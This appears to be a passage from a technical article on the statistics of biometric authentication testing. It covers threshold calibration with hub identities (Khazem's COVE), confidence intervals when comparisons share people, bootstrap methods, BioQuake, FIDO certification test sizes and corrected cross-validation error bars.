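A single threshold can give users different error rates if their scores differ in level. Suppose user A's genuine scores average 0.8 and the scores of impostors claiming to be A average 0.4, while the averages for user B are 0.6 and 0.2. All the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a global threshold of 0.5, the system wrongly accepts 15.9% of impostors claiming to be A and wrongly rejects 15.9% of B's genuine logins. Averaged over the two users, the FAR and FRR are both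 8.0%. Separate thresholds of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B would reduce all these error rates to 2.3%.

Many studies calculate an EER for each user and average the results, which assumes that the system has found the ideal threshold for every user. A real system has to estimate each threshold from a few enrolment samples. If it sets the threshold at the lowest of ten genuine scores, and later logins follow the same distribution, the average FRR will be 1/11, or 9.1%, but about 11% of users will have an FRR above 20%. Averaging the EERs leaves out this estimation error and also fits each threshold to random variation in the user's test scores. The evaluator should therefore set personal thresholds exactly as the deployed system would, and measure the errors on later logins.

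A system can also use impostor scores to set a personal threshold. At enrolment, it can compare the new user's template with samples from people in its development data. With 1,000 people and one sample from each, this gives 1,000 impostor scores, too few to set a threshold for a FAR of one in 100,000. Pooling scores across the 1,000 people gives 499,500 different pairs, but these contain less information than the same number of independent pairs would.

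### Why pairs of identities are not independent

*Identities, Not Pairs* (Khazem, 2026) examines how a developer sets the threshold using *m* calibration identities, which serve as the validation identities. The developer compares samples from these identities and sets the threshold so that only a share α of the pairs, the target FAR, score above it. Each identity appears in *m* − 1 pairs, so among 1,000 people, a single hub that resembles a tenth of the others adds about 100 high scores. If the sample happens to contain no hub, all of those high scores are missing.

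Khazem proves a limit on what any threshold calculated from the calibration identities alone can guarantee. The proof involves *m* + 2 people, of whom *m* serve for calibration. In an impostor attempt, one of the remaining two tries to log in as the other. Exactly one of the *m* + 2 people is a hub, who scores at least *c* against a share ρ of other people.

- The hub is equally likely to be any of the *m* + 2 people, so it takes part in the attempt with probability 2/(*m* + 2).
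- When it does, the calibration set contains no hub. The system therefore sets its threshold just as it would in a population without hubs.
- If that threshold is at or below *c*, the system accepts the impostor with probability at least ρ.

The FAR is therefore at least the product of these probabilities. To keep it at or below α, the system must satisfy

P(threshold ≤ *c*, with no hub in the calibration set) ≤ (*m* + 2)α / 2ρ

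With 1,000 calibration identities, a target FAR of one in 100,000 and a hub that matches 10% of people, the right-hand side is 5%. A system that guarantees its FAR must therefore set the threshold above the hub's score in at least 95% of ordinary calibration sets, and it will then reject any genuine user who scores no higher than the hub. The system could always accept scores at that level only if its target FAR were about one in 5,000 or higher. Based on the number of pairs, targets near one in 500,000 had seemed achievable.

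If being a hub is a property of the person, collecting more samples from the same 1,000 people doesn't remove the limit. However, the theorem describes the worst case across all populations that could contain such hubs, and a particular system may have none.

### Ranking the login among all pairs

The proof relies on a threshold that ignores the two people in the attempt. Khazem's alternative, called COVE, uses their samples too. It adds the login sample and the enrolled sample to the calibration set and ranks their score among all the pairs that the enlarged set can form:

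*N* = (*m* + 2)(*m* + 1)/2

COVE ranks the login pair by score, with the highest score first and ties counted against the pair, and accepts when its rank *R* satisfies *R*/*N* ≤ α. With 1,000 calibration identities, *N* is 501,501, so at a target α of one in 100,000 the login pair must rank in the top five.

The guarantee follows from symmetry. If an impostor and an unrelated user come from the same population as the calibration identities, their pair is equally likely to occupy any place in the ranking. Its chance of being in the top five is therefore at most 5 in 501,501, even if the pairs aren't independent.

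The ranking also limits false accepts from hubs, people who resemble many others. An impostor who is a hub scores highly against many calibration identities, and those pairs can push the login pair out of the top places. In this example, COVE accepts any given impostor sample at most 5 times in 1,001, or about 0.5%, even if it comes from a hub. A fixed threshold below the hub's score would accept it 10% of the time. For the same reason, COVE rejects genuine users more often if they are hubs.

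At every login, the system has to compare both samples with all the calibration identities. Khazem measured an average of 0.7 microseconds per login with 1,000 identities, on a graphics processor handling logins in bulk. An authenticator for people would also have to keep the calibration identities' biometric data available at login, which an operator might prefer to avoid.

### Khazem's experiments

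Khazem tested the method on six collections of photographs and eight general-purpose image networks, without training the networks further. In most experiments, he repeated the calibration 200 or 500 times for each collection and network. Each repetition drew new calibration identities with one image each, then ran 500,000 impostor attempts and 20,000 genuine ones with the remaining identities. Across 903 comparisons, the median ratio of COVE's FAR to the guaranteed level was 1.001, and the FAR did not differ significantly from that level in any comparison.

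The usual method, which takes the threshold directly from the ranked calibration pairs, was less reliable. Where the calibration set was large enough to expect at least one pair above the threshold, the FAR exceeded its target by more than 10% in 36% of cases and reached 2.87 times the target in the worst case.

Developers sometimes add a safety margin by treating the pairs as independent trials and requiring the upper end of a binomial confidence interval to meet the target. A threshold chosen this way should miss the target for at most 5% of calibration sets. The median miss rate was 8% with up to 30 identities and 42% with 3,000 or more, and the worst case was 55%.

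The margin fails more often in larger studies because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of identities. Khazem measures how unequal the identities are by κ, the variance of their individual false accept rates divided by the square of the average rate. The true standard error of the measured FAR exceeds the binomial one by a factor of

√(1 + 2(*m* − 2)κα/(1 − α))

At a FAR of one in 10,000, κ ranged from 4.9 to 76 across the eight combinations of collection and network that Khazem measured. These values give a factor between 1.4 and 4.0 with 1,000 identities, and between 3.3 and 12.4 with 10,000.

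COVE gives a weaker guarantee than the binomial margin, so comparing their failure rates directly would be misleading. It controls the FAR on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. For a single set, the measured FAR exceeded the guaranteed level in a median of 46% of draws. COVE therefore does not give a developer who has only one calibration set assurance about that set.

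COVE also accepted nearly as many genuine pairs as an ideal global threshold. In settings where the two other methods with a valid average guarantee could accept nothing, its acceptance rate for genuine pairs had a median of 100% of the ideal threshold's rate and a minimum of 83%. But even the ideal threshold performed badly at these strict targets. In the twelve main settings, COVE accepted between 1.5% and 29% of genuine pairs, so its FRR was at least 71%. Penalising hubs by adjusting each score for how closely the two samples resemble a separate group of identities often doubled or tripled acceptance, but lowered it in 24% of the combinations tested.

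### Where the guarantee stops

The collections show objects, birds, cars, garments and landmarks, so an "identity" might be one product or one species of bird. Khazem did not study faces or any other way of recognising people. The theorem and the guarantee are mathematical and would apply to data from people if the data met their assumptions, but the factor of 2.87 and the 55% could be quite different for a face or brainwave system.

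The main assumption is that the calibration identities, the impostor and the enrolled user are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their places would not change the probabilities. Many authenticators would violate this assumption. For example, an enrolled template averaged from ten recordings is less noisy than the single sample presented at login, and students recruited for calibration may differ from a bank's customers. When Khazem calibrated on six product categories and tested on six others, COVE's FAR ranged from 0.33 to 2.48 times the guaranteed level.

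The guarantee also covers only zero-effort impostors. An attacker who forges a particular victim's face chooses a sample to match that victim, so the pair is no longer like other impostor pairs. The ranking might offer some protection against master faces, which should score highly against many calibration identities as well as the victim, but Khazem did not test this.

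## Error bars within one test when comparisons share identities

The binomial margins in Khazem's experiments often failed because they were calculated as if every pair of people were an independent trial. The error bar on any measured FAR or attack success rate can be wrong for the same reason. The size of the problem is easiest to see by comparison with independent trials.

### Independent trials

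Suppose 500 people each try once to log in as someone else, and nobody appears in more than one attempt. If the system accepts a share *p̂* of *n* such attempts, the binomial standard error is

√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

The simplest 95% interval, the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of *p̂*. It works well for rates near the middle of the range but badly for rates near zero, where a good authenticator's FAR should be.

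| Accepted, out of 500 | Wald interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% to 1.9% | 0.4% to 2.3% |
| 1 | −0.2% to 0.6% | 0.04% to 1.1% |
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.8% |

The Wald interval includes impossible negative rates when there is one accept. With no accepts, it shrinks to a single point at zero, wrongly implying certainty that the system never errs. The problem is that its standard error is calculated from the observed rate, which is zero when there are no accepts.

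The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true rate *p* for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, with the standard error calculated from *p* itself. Writing *z* for 1.96, its ends are

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With no accepts, the lower end is zero and the upper end is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), or about 3.84/*n* when *n* is large.

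The rule of three is a shortcut for the same case. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no accepts in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so an evaluator who sees no accepts can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. For 500 attempts, that is 0.6%. This is lower than Wilson's 0.8% mainly because the rule of three is one-sided and allows a 5% chance of error above the limit, while a two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5%. At 80% confidence, the one-sided limit is 1.61/*n*.

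### How shared identities widen the error bar

Few studies have enough people to use each person in only one comparison. With one sample from each of 40 people, an evaluator can compare 780 pairs, but every person appears in 39 of them. One hub can therefore change many results at once, as in Khazem's calibration sets.

Fogliato and colleagues give the variance of the measured FAR when the evaluator compares everyone with everyone else. Let *G* be the number of people, and let *Y*₁₂ be 1 if the system accepts the comparison between persons 1 and 2, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

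Var(FAR) = 2/(*G*(*G* − 1)) × Var(*Y*₁₂) + 4(*G* − 2)/(*G*(*G* − 1)) × Cov(*Y*₁₂, *Y*₁₃)

The first term is the binomial variance for *G*(*G* − 1)/2 pairs. The second term arises because each pair shares a member with 2(*G* − 2) other pairs. Its covariance equals the variance of people's individual FARs, so the covariance is zero only if everyone is equally likely to match a stranger.

If ρ is the correlation between two comparisons that share a person, the true variance is 1 + 2(*G* − 2)ρ times the binomial variance. This multiplier is the square of the factor that Khazem expressed using κ. Dividing the number of pairs by the multiplier gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would leave the same uncertainty.

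The table uses an invented system with a FAR of 1% and ρ = 0.02, so individual FARs have a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points.

| People | Pairs | Effective sample size | Standard error if pairs were independent (points) | True standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 780 | 310 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 1,010 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| 245 | 29,890 | 2,790 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 12,200 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

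Even a correlation of 0.02 between comparisons that share a person makes the binomial standard error too small by a factor of 1.6 with 40 people and 6.4 with 1,000, because so many pairs overlap. In simulations by Fogliato and colleagues, Wilson intervals that treated all comparisons as independent became less reliable as the number of people rose from 5 to 100.

Using five photographs per person instead of one would give 25 times as many impostor comparisons without adding any people, which can widen the gap between the two standard errors.

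The FRR's error bar is simpler to calculate, because each genuine comparison involves only one person. The evaluator can calculate an FRR for each person, then divide the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of people to get the standard error. On a collection of police mugshots, Fogliato and colleagues found that using more than 10 to 15 images per person barely narrowed the interval for the FRR.

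An evaluator who can't run every comparison should spread the chosen ones over as many people as possible. A thousand comparisons are independent if they pair up 2,000 people and use each person once. Pairing 46 people in every possible way also gives about a thousand comparisons (1,035), but many of them share a person. Fogliato and colleagues recommend choosing the people used least so far for each new comparison.

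### Putting the overlap into the Wilson interval

To adjust the Wilson interval, Fogliato and colleagues replace *n* with an estimate of the effective sample size:

FAR × (1 − FAR) / estimated Var(FAR)

The evaluator estimates the covariance from the test data by checking whether people who have one false accept tend to have others. The two invented tests below each have 40 people and eight false accepts among 780 pairs, a FAR of 1.0%.

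| People involved in the eight false accepts | Effective sample size | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three people twice, ten people once | about 780 | 0.5% to 2.0% |
| One person in all eight, eight others once | 107 | 0.2% to 5.3% |

The first pattern is roughly what chance would produce. In the second, one person causes every false accept, so the FAR depends mostly on how common such people are, and the test has found only one. Readers can't tell the two patterns apart if a report gives only "8 of 780".

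### No false accepts among 780 pairs

Now suppose the same 40 people produce no false accepts. If the 780 pairs were independent, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval would be 3.84/783.84, or about 0.5%. But the adjusted interval depends on an estimate of how much people differ, which a test without false accepts can't provide. The estimated rate and variance are both zero, so the formula for the effective sample size divides zero by zero.

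For this reason, Fogliato and colleagues set a minimum effective sample size of half the number of people, rounded down. Here that minimum is 20, which gives an upper limit of 3.84/23.84, or about 16%. The upper limit for the same result can be 0.5% or 16%, depending on what the evaluator assumes about the overlap.

The number 20 comes from dividing the 40 people into 20 separate pairs. The comparisons within these pairs are independent because no two of them share a person. The 16% is conservative because using only these 20 comparisons would discard the other 760, which usually contain some further information.

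The variance formula gives the same number. The correlation between two comparisons that share a person can't exceed one half, and at that value the effective sample size is exactly *G*/2. A population comes close to this worst case if nearly all its false accepts involve a few people who match everybody. If 9% of people were like that, about 17% of impostor attempts would succeed because the impostor or the victim would be one of them, yet a random group of 40 would include none of them 2.3% of the time. A test of 40 people therefore can't confidently rule out a FAR of 16% without some assumption about such people.

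Such an extreme population is unlikely, and outside evidence can justify a smaller limit. If an earlier, larger test of the same system suggested a correlation of 0.02, the effective sample size would be 310 and the limit about 1.2%. The evaluator should then report where the correlation came from, since it was not estimated from the 40 people.

### Four ways to resample people

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without a formula for the variance. The evaluator draws a new data set at random from the observed one, recalculates the error rate, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the resulting rates form the interval. Drawing individual comparisons would treat them as independent, so researchers have developed versions that draw people instead, and Fogliato and colleagues compared four of them.

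| Bootstrap | Data used in each repetition | Estimated variance of the FAR |
|---|---|---|
| Subsets | People drawn with replacement, each with all their comparisons against the original group | Too small |
| Two-level | The same, followed by a random draw from each person's comparisons | Too small |
| Vertex | People drawn with replacement, with only the comparisons among those drawn | About right in large samples, otherwise too large |
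| Double-or-nothing | A random half of the people, chosen by a coin toss for each, with only the comparisons among them | About right in large samples, otherwise too large |

The subsets bootstrap underestimates variance because every impostor comparison involves two people and the method resamples only one of them. If a hub is not drawn, the hub's comparisons with everyone who was drawn still stay in the resample. In large samples, the formulas in the paper imply that the estimated variance is only a quarter of the true variance. The intervals are then half as wide as they should be, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true FAR about 67% of the time. The second step of the two-level version adds some variation but doesn't correct the problem.

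The vertex bootstrap resamples the people on both sides of each comparison. Someone drawn twice would have to be compared with themselves, which is not an impostor comparison, so the method substitutes the overall FAR for that result. Double-or-nothing avoids this problem because each person is either included or left out. However, when comparisons that share a person are barely correlated, double-or-nothing gives about three times the true variance, which makes its intervals about 1.7 times as wide as they should be.

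For the FRR, all four methods do reasonably well in large samples, since a genuine comparison involves only one person.

### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Fogliato and colleagues checked these predictions on artificial data, where they could calculate the true error rates. Each data set had 50 people and five samples per person, which gives 30,625 impostor comparisons. They generated up to 1,000 such data sets and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate.

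At a FAR of 1%, the adjusted Wilson, vertex and double-or-nothing intervals had close to the stated coverage. The subsets, two-level and unadjusted Wilson intervals were too narrow. At 0.1%, the adjusted Wilson interval was still about right, but the vertex and double-or-nothing intervals were too wide to be useful.

Every bootstrap had trouble with very rare errors. If a test has no false accepts, every resampled dataset also has none, and the interval is again 0% to 0%. Tests with no errors were common enough at an FRR of 0.1% to cause severe undercoverage. An evaluator who sees no errors therefore can't use a bootstrap and needs the Wilson interval or the rule of three, with an effective sample size.

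They then repeated the test on the mugshots, with about 400,000 images of 65,000 people. They used half the collection to find the thresholds that gave each target error rate, and drew groups of 50 people from the other half. They left out the subsets and two-level methods, which had already done badly. At FARs of 0.1% and 1%, the intervals they tested had roughly the right coverage. At a FAR of 0.01%, the vertex and double-or-nothing intervals contained the true rate much too rarely, while the adjusted Wilson interval did better. At an FRR of 1%, coverage was too low for all the methods.

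One explanation they offer is that photographs of different people may not be independent either. Mugshots taken on the same day may share a camera, background and lighting, and no method that resamples people one at a time can account for that. The true rates were also estimates, so the measured coverage is less certain.

Tests on photographs of species, recordings of speakers and product reviews gave similar results at a FAR of 1%. Fogliato and colleagues generally recommend the adjusted Wilson interval, with the vertex or double-or-nothing bootstrap as good alternatives when errors are common enough for the sample size. They strongly advise against the other methods. Raising the nominal confidence level of a method whose intervals are too narrow doesn't make it a better choice, because at low FARs, methods with equal coverage produced intervals of equal width.

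### Attack trials grouped by victim and batch

In the fixed-victim table of results, attempts in the same row share a victim and attempts in the same column share attacker data, so the evaluator has to resample both rows and columns.

1. Draw victims at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original table.
2. Separately, draw the same number of batches as in the original table, also with replacement.
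3. For each drawn victim and each drawn batch, take the whole cell, including every seed and every try.
4. Average the cells and record the result.
5. Repeat at least 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the averages.

In the earlier example with four victims and three batches, one repetition might draw victims A, A, C and D and batches 1, 3 and 3. Those twelve cells average 38%, compared with 34% in the original table. Victims and attacker-known identities are different people, so the self-comparisons that complicate the vertex bootstrap can't occur.

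The evaluator has to use the same drawn batches for every victim. Drawing new ones for each victim would repeat the mistake of the subsets bootstrap, because a strong batch would be drawn for some victims and not others, so its effect would average out.

The claim determines what to resample. If it covers only these victims, the evaluator keeps all of them in every repetition and redraws only the batches. If the attacker is limited to these batches, the evaluator redraws only the victims. The table gives the standard error that each kind of resampling would produce, on average, in the earlier example of 30 victims, ten batches and three seeds.

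| What the evaluator redraws | Claim | Resampled standard error (points) | Correct value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims and batches | New victims, any similar batch | 3.0 | 3.05 |
| Batches, the same for every victim | These victims, any similar batch | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| Batches, drawn separately for each victim | These victims, any similar batch | 0.4 | 1.35 |
| The 900 individual success rates | New victims, any similar batch | 0.6 | 3.05 |

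Even the correct versions come out slightly low, because a resampled group varies a little less than a new one would. This matters most with few batches, so with fewer than about ten it is safer to calculate the interval from the spread of the batch averages, as in the section on fixed victims.

Resampling also can't help when the attack never succeeds. Suppose all 900 attacks in the worked example failed. Treating them as independent would give a 95% upper limit of 3/900, or 0.3%. But the attacks came from only ten batches, and if 26% of all possible batches produced a successful attack, ten random batches would still all fail about 5% of the time. Similarly, 30 random victims would all escape about 5% of the time if 9.5% of users were vulnerable. The report should give the numbers of victims and batches beside the zero, because the 900 attacks alone would make the result look much more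 certain than it is.

### A rule based only on comparisons

Many biometric studies report no uncertainty. To encourage researchers to report it, *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets* (Fallahi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simple measure called BioQuake, which is half the width of a binomial range around the error rate, divided by the error rate. A BioQuake of 0.1 means that the true rate should lie within 10% of the measured one, so if the measured FAR is 1%, the true FAR should be between 0.9% and 1.1%.

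At 95% confidence, they give three rules for the number of comparisons needed.

| Intended relative uncertainty | Comparisons needed | For an error rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 370 / error rate | 370,000 |
| 6% | 1,000 / error rate | 1 million |
| 1% | 38,300 / error rate | 38.3 million |

The 6% rule is the easiest to remember. It amounts to running the test until about 1,000 errors have occurred, whatever the error rate.

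Fallahi and colleagues applied the measure to published results on 62 data sets, counting a data set more than once if studies had used it differently. The sets covered faces, fingerprints, irises, walking, typing, eye movements, brainwaves and heart signals. The uncertainty exceeded 30% of the reported value for 24 of the 62 FRRs and 16 of the 62 FARs. It exceeded 50% for 18 of the FRRs and 11 of the FARs. Only 23 of the 62 data sets had enough impostor comparisons to measure a FAR of 0.1% under the 6% rule. In the standard test on Labeled Faces in the Wild, which has 3,000 impostor comparisons, a reported FAR of 0.2% is based on six errors.

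These figures are probably optimistic, because BioQuake treats all comparisons as independent, regardless of how many people they come from. One private data set had 239.5 million impostor comparisons, enough under the 6% rule to measure a FAR of about four in a million. But those comparisons came from only 45 people, who form 990 different pairs.

Fallahi and colleagues could not have detected this problem with their experiments. They drew random samples of between 0.1% and 10% of the comparisons from three large collections of face photographs, and found that the error rates varied about as much as BioQuake predicted. But a small random sample of comparisons from a fixed group of people behaves almost like a set of independent trials. To learn how the error rate would vary with a new group, they would have had to resample the people. They acknowledge that BioQuake may be inaccurate when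 there are few people relative to the number of samples, and describe it as a lower bound on uncertainty.

BioQuake is useful in that role. A study that fails the 6% rule certainly has too few comparisons for that precision, but one that passes may still have too few people, so the evaluator has to check that too.

### How FIDO sets the size of a test

Certification rules have to turn these ideas into fixed numbers. The FIDO Alliance published version 4.1 of its biometric requirements in January 2025, and its *Resource Documentation* lists that version as active. The requirements define four levels for authenticators.

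| Requirement | BioLevel 1 | BioLevel 1+ | BioLevel 2 | BioLevel 2+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects for FAR and FRR | 25 | 245 | 25 | 245 |
| FAR limit | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
| FRR limit | 7% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Subjects for attacks with fakes | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Limit on accepted attacks, for each kind of fake | 15% | 15% | 7% | 7% |
| Most accepts allowed in 150 attacks | 22 | 22 | 10 | 10 |

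One passage in the requirements gives a FAR limit of one in 10,000 for BioLevel 2, but the summary table and the test-size calculation both use 1%. *Information About Evaluations* (Bhattacharjee, 2025), an accredited laboratory's guide based on an earlier version of the rules, also uses 1%.

Each subject makes ten genuine login attempts. The laboratory stores these and compares them with every other subject's enrolled reference to measure the FAR at a threshold the vendor fixes in advance. The upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval for the FAR must be below the limit. If the interval works as intended, a system whose true FAR is exactly at the limit still has about one chance in five of passing.

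The laboratory calculates the interval from at least 1,000 bootstrap samples. For each sample, it draws subjects with replacement, then draws a new set of enrolled references for each subject, and finally draws from that subject's login attempts. This closely resembles the two-level bootstrap. Because the references are redrawn for each subject, the reference of an enrolled person who is easy to impersonate turns up about equally often in every bootstrap sample. The interval therefore hardly reflects the chance that another test group would contain no such person, or three of them, and it is probably too narrow when false accepts are concentrated in a few people. FIDO illustrated its procedure with a simulation that scattered the errors at random over 298,900 comparisons, so the simulation couldn't reveal this problem.

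### Zero accepts in a FIDO test

When a test has no false accepts, FIDO uses the 80% version of the rule of three, 1.61/*N*. It sets *N* to the number of pairs of subjects and ignores each person's ten attempts. This is more cautious than counting every comparison, but it still treats pairs that share a person as independent. The last column shows 1.61/*N* with *N* set to the worst-case effective sample size, half the number of subjects.

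| Subjects | Pairs | FAR limit to meet | 80% upper limit, independent pairs | 80% upper limit, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 300 | 1% | 0.54% | 13% |
| 245 | 29,890 | 0.01% | 0.005% | 1.3% |

FIDO could not realistically require enough subjects for the worst case, because showing a FAR below 0.01% using pairs with nobody in common would take at least 32,200 people, even with no false accepts. A pass with 245 subjects is therefore good evidence of a FAR below 0.01% only if false accepts are not heavily concentrated in a few people. The laboratory can partly check this by reporting how many false accepts each subject was involved in, but only if the test produced some.

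When the FRR test produces no errors, FIDO counts each subject only once, which avoids treating comparisons from the same subject as independent. With 25 subjects, the 80% upper confidence limit on the FRR is 1.61/25, or 6.4%, just under the 7% allowed.

A test can also have more subjects than people. In a fingerprint test, up to four fingers from one person may count as separate subjects, so 123 people are enough for the 245 subjects of the higher levels. The laboratory leaves out comparisons between fingers of the same person, but errors on those fingers may still be related, for example because the person has dry skin or presses lightly.

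Vendors seeking BioLevel 1 or 2 must also document a FAR of one in 10,000 or better from their own tests. The laboratory compares this figure with the average FAR in its bootstrap samples. With 25 subjects and ten attempts each, it has 6,000 impostor comparisons, so a single false accept would give a FAR of about one in 6,000 and contradict the vendor's figure. If there were no false accepts, the result would be consistent with any figure, however low.

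### Fifteen people and 2,100 attacks

The attack test uses even fewer people. The laboratory makes fourteen kinds of fake for each of 15 enrolled subjects and presents each fake ten times, for 150 attacks per kind and 2,100 in total. Each kind must meet the limit on its own, but FIDO applies the limit to the observed rate and requires no confidence interval.

At BioLevel 2, a system can pass with ten accepts in 150 attacks, or 6.7%. The attacks are ten presentations of each of 15 fakes, so they are not independent. If they were, the 95% Wilson interval would be 3.7% to 11.8%. If all ten accepts came from one fake that always worked, the system would get the same certificate, but the result would be one vulnerable person in 15, and the interval would be 1.2% to 30%.

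A fingerprint system from Elan Microelectronics passed at this level, according to Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime*. Its FAR was 0% against a limit of 1%, its FRR was 3.6% against a limit of 7%, and it accepted fewer than 1% of 2,100 attacks. If the laboratory tested the minimum of 25 subjects, the 80% upper confidence limit on the FAR is 0.54% for independent pairs, and higher if some fingers match unusually many others. The attack result is strong evidence about the 15 subjects and 14 kinds of fake tested. But even if one kind of fake never worked on any of the 15, it could still work on up to 18% of users, at 95% confidence.

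The same test provides little evidence of how the system performs over time, because the laboratory may collect all the samples in one visit. It also includes no attack that learns from other people's data. To support a claim of resistance to such an attack, a vendor has to run a separate test with enough victims and enough batches of identities the attacker knows.

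## Error bars across repeated runs and comparisons between systems

Such a test produces a result for each batch, seed or split of the data. Reports usually give only the average and a plus-or-minus figure that is often too small.

### What "plus or minus" stands for

Suppose an attack succeeds 30% of the time on average over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A plus-or-minus figure reported with that average could be any of the three quantities defined in the first section.

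| Reported result | Plus-or-minus figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 ± 4.0% | Standard deviation | How far a single run typically lies from the average |
| 30 ± 1.3% | Standard error, 4/√10 | How uncertain the average is, if the runs are independent |
| 30 ± 2.9% | Half the width of the 95% confidence interval | A range for the true average, under the same assumption |

A reader who mistakes the 1.3 for a standard deviation will think the attack works equally well no matter who supplies the data. The caption therefore has to state the quantity, the number of runs and what changed between them, as in "mean ± standard deviation over ten disjoint batches of 20 people, same victims".

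The standard deviation is more useful to an operator who wants to know how much worse security could be against an unusually lucky attacker. Claims about the average or about a difference between two systems require the confidence interval.

Hanna and colleagues state in their captions that the error bars are standard deviations over different choices of radio transmitters. There were ten choices, but dividing the standard deviations by √10 to get a standard error would understate the uncertainty, because all ten came from the same 163 devices. Each test had 63 unknown transmitters, and any two tests shared about 39% of them on average.

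### Why repeated splits are not separate experiments

Repeated random splits have the same problem. If an evaluator draws ten random 80/20 splits from a data set of 60 people, each split has 48 people for training and 12 for testing, and any two training groups share at least 36 people. If these 60 people are unusually easy to tell apart, all ten results will be too good, and the evaluator won't be able to detect this from the spread between them.

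Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, give a formula for the variance of the average over *K* random splits, which they take from a 2003 paper by Nadeau and Bengio. Let σ² be the variance of a single split's result over all the data sets that the evaluator might have collected, and let ρ be the correlation between two splits of the same data set. Then

variance of the average = σ²/*K* + (1 − 1/*K*)ρσ²

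More splits shrink the first term towards zero, but the second term approaches ρσ² and stays there.

The evaluator can't determine ρ from the results, because a peculiarity of the 60 people that lowers every measured error by two points looks the same as a true error two points lower. K-fold cross-validation has the same problem, because each sample is used for training in some folds and for testing in another, which makes the errors in different folds correlated. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no formula applied to a single run of k-fold cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of its variance for every kind of data. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani point out in *Cross-validation* (2021) that this doesn't rule out good estimates by other means, such as running the cross-validation more than once.

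### The Nadeau–Bengio correction

Nadeau and Bengio's remedy is to guess ρ. They set it to the share of the data in the test set, which is 0.2 for an 80/20 split. The standard deviation *s* among the observed splits leaves out whatever the splits have in common, so *s*² estimates only (1 − ρ)σ². Putting both into the formula above gives

corrected standard error = *s* × √(1/*K* + *n*_test/*n*_train)

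The naive standard error has only 1/*K* under the root. For ten 80/20 splits with a standard deviation of 4 points, the naive standard error is 4 × √0.1, or 1.26 points, and the corrected one is 4 × √(0.1 + 0.25), or 2.37. The half-width of a 95% interval is the corrected standard error times the critical value of the t-distribution with *K* − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 2.26 for ten splits.

| Splits | Naive standard error | Corrected standard error | Naive 95% half-width | Corrected 95% half-width |
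|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.26 | 2.37 | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 2.15 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 2.04 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 3.9 |

With 100 splits, the naive interval implies a precision of less than one point, although the study has only 60 people. The corrected standard error never falls below 2.0. Under the assumption about ρ, and if people are the only source of variation, testing one fixed system once on all 60 people would also give a standard error of 2.0.

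The guess for ρ amounts to assuming that models from two splits make the same mistakes on the people they both test. This is nearly true for stable methods. In simulations with an 80/20 split, Eve and colleagues found that 200 splits of a ridge regression, a simple linear method, were as informative as a test set about five times the size of a single split's, the same gain as testing everyone once. For a less stable method built on random features, the gain was 15-fold, because each trained model made partly different mistakes and averaging cancelled them. The correction may therefore be too cautious for neural networks, although these gains don't account for variation in true accuracy between trained models.

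Retraining on one fixed split reduces uncertainty much less. It averages out the errors specific to each training run, but every run is tested on the same people. If a method's training has no randomness, retraining doesn't reduce uncertainty at all.

### How the interval methods compare

Several studies have checked how often such intervals contain the true error. Bates and colleagues simulated a difficult problem with 90 samples and 1,000 features, and computed 90% intervals from ordinary cross-validation as if the errors were independent. The intervals missed the true error 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss it only 10% of the time.

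The largest comparison is by Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*. They tested 13 methods on 19 sources of data, nearly all simulated, usually drawing 500 data sets from each and measuring the true error on 100,000 further samples. Three methods did best:

- **The corrected interval described above.** They recommend it for more than about 100 samples, with at least 25 random splits and 90% of the data used for training. With smaller training shares its coverage was worse.
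- **Conservative-Z**, also from Nadeau and Bengio. The evaluator divides the data into two halves, runs the repeated splits separately within each, and compares the two averages. The halves have no samples in common, so their difference reveals the variation that splits of a single data set conceal. It is conservative because each half has only half the data.
- **The nested cross-validation of Bates and colleagues.** The evaluator holds out one fold, cross-validates on the rest, and compares that estimate with the error on the held-out fold. After subtracting the noise due to the fold's limited size, the average squared difference shows how far cross-validation tends to be from the truth.

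The last method's name is confusing because its inner loop measures uncertainty, whereas the inner loop of the nested validation described earlier chooses settings. The method also takes a lot of computation. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) notes that it runs cross-validation many times, with many model fits in each run. With the 25 repetitions and five folds that Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues recommend for small data sets, it takes about 625 fits, compared with 25 for the corrected interval. It also requires an error that is an average over single samples. The EER is not such an average, so a study that reports it would have to use one of the other two methods.

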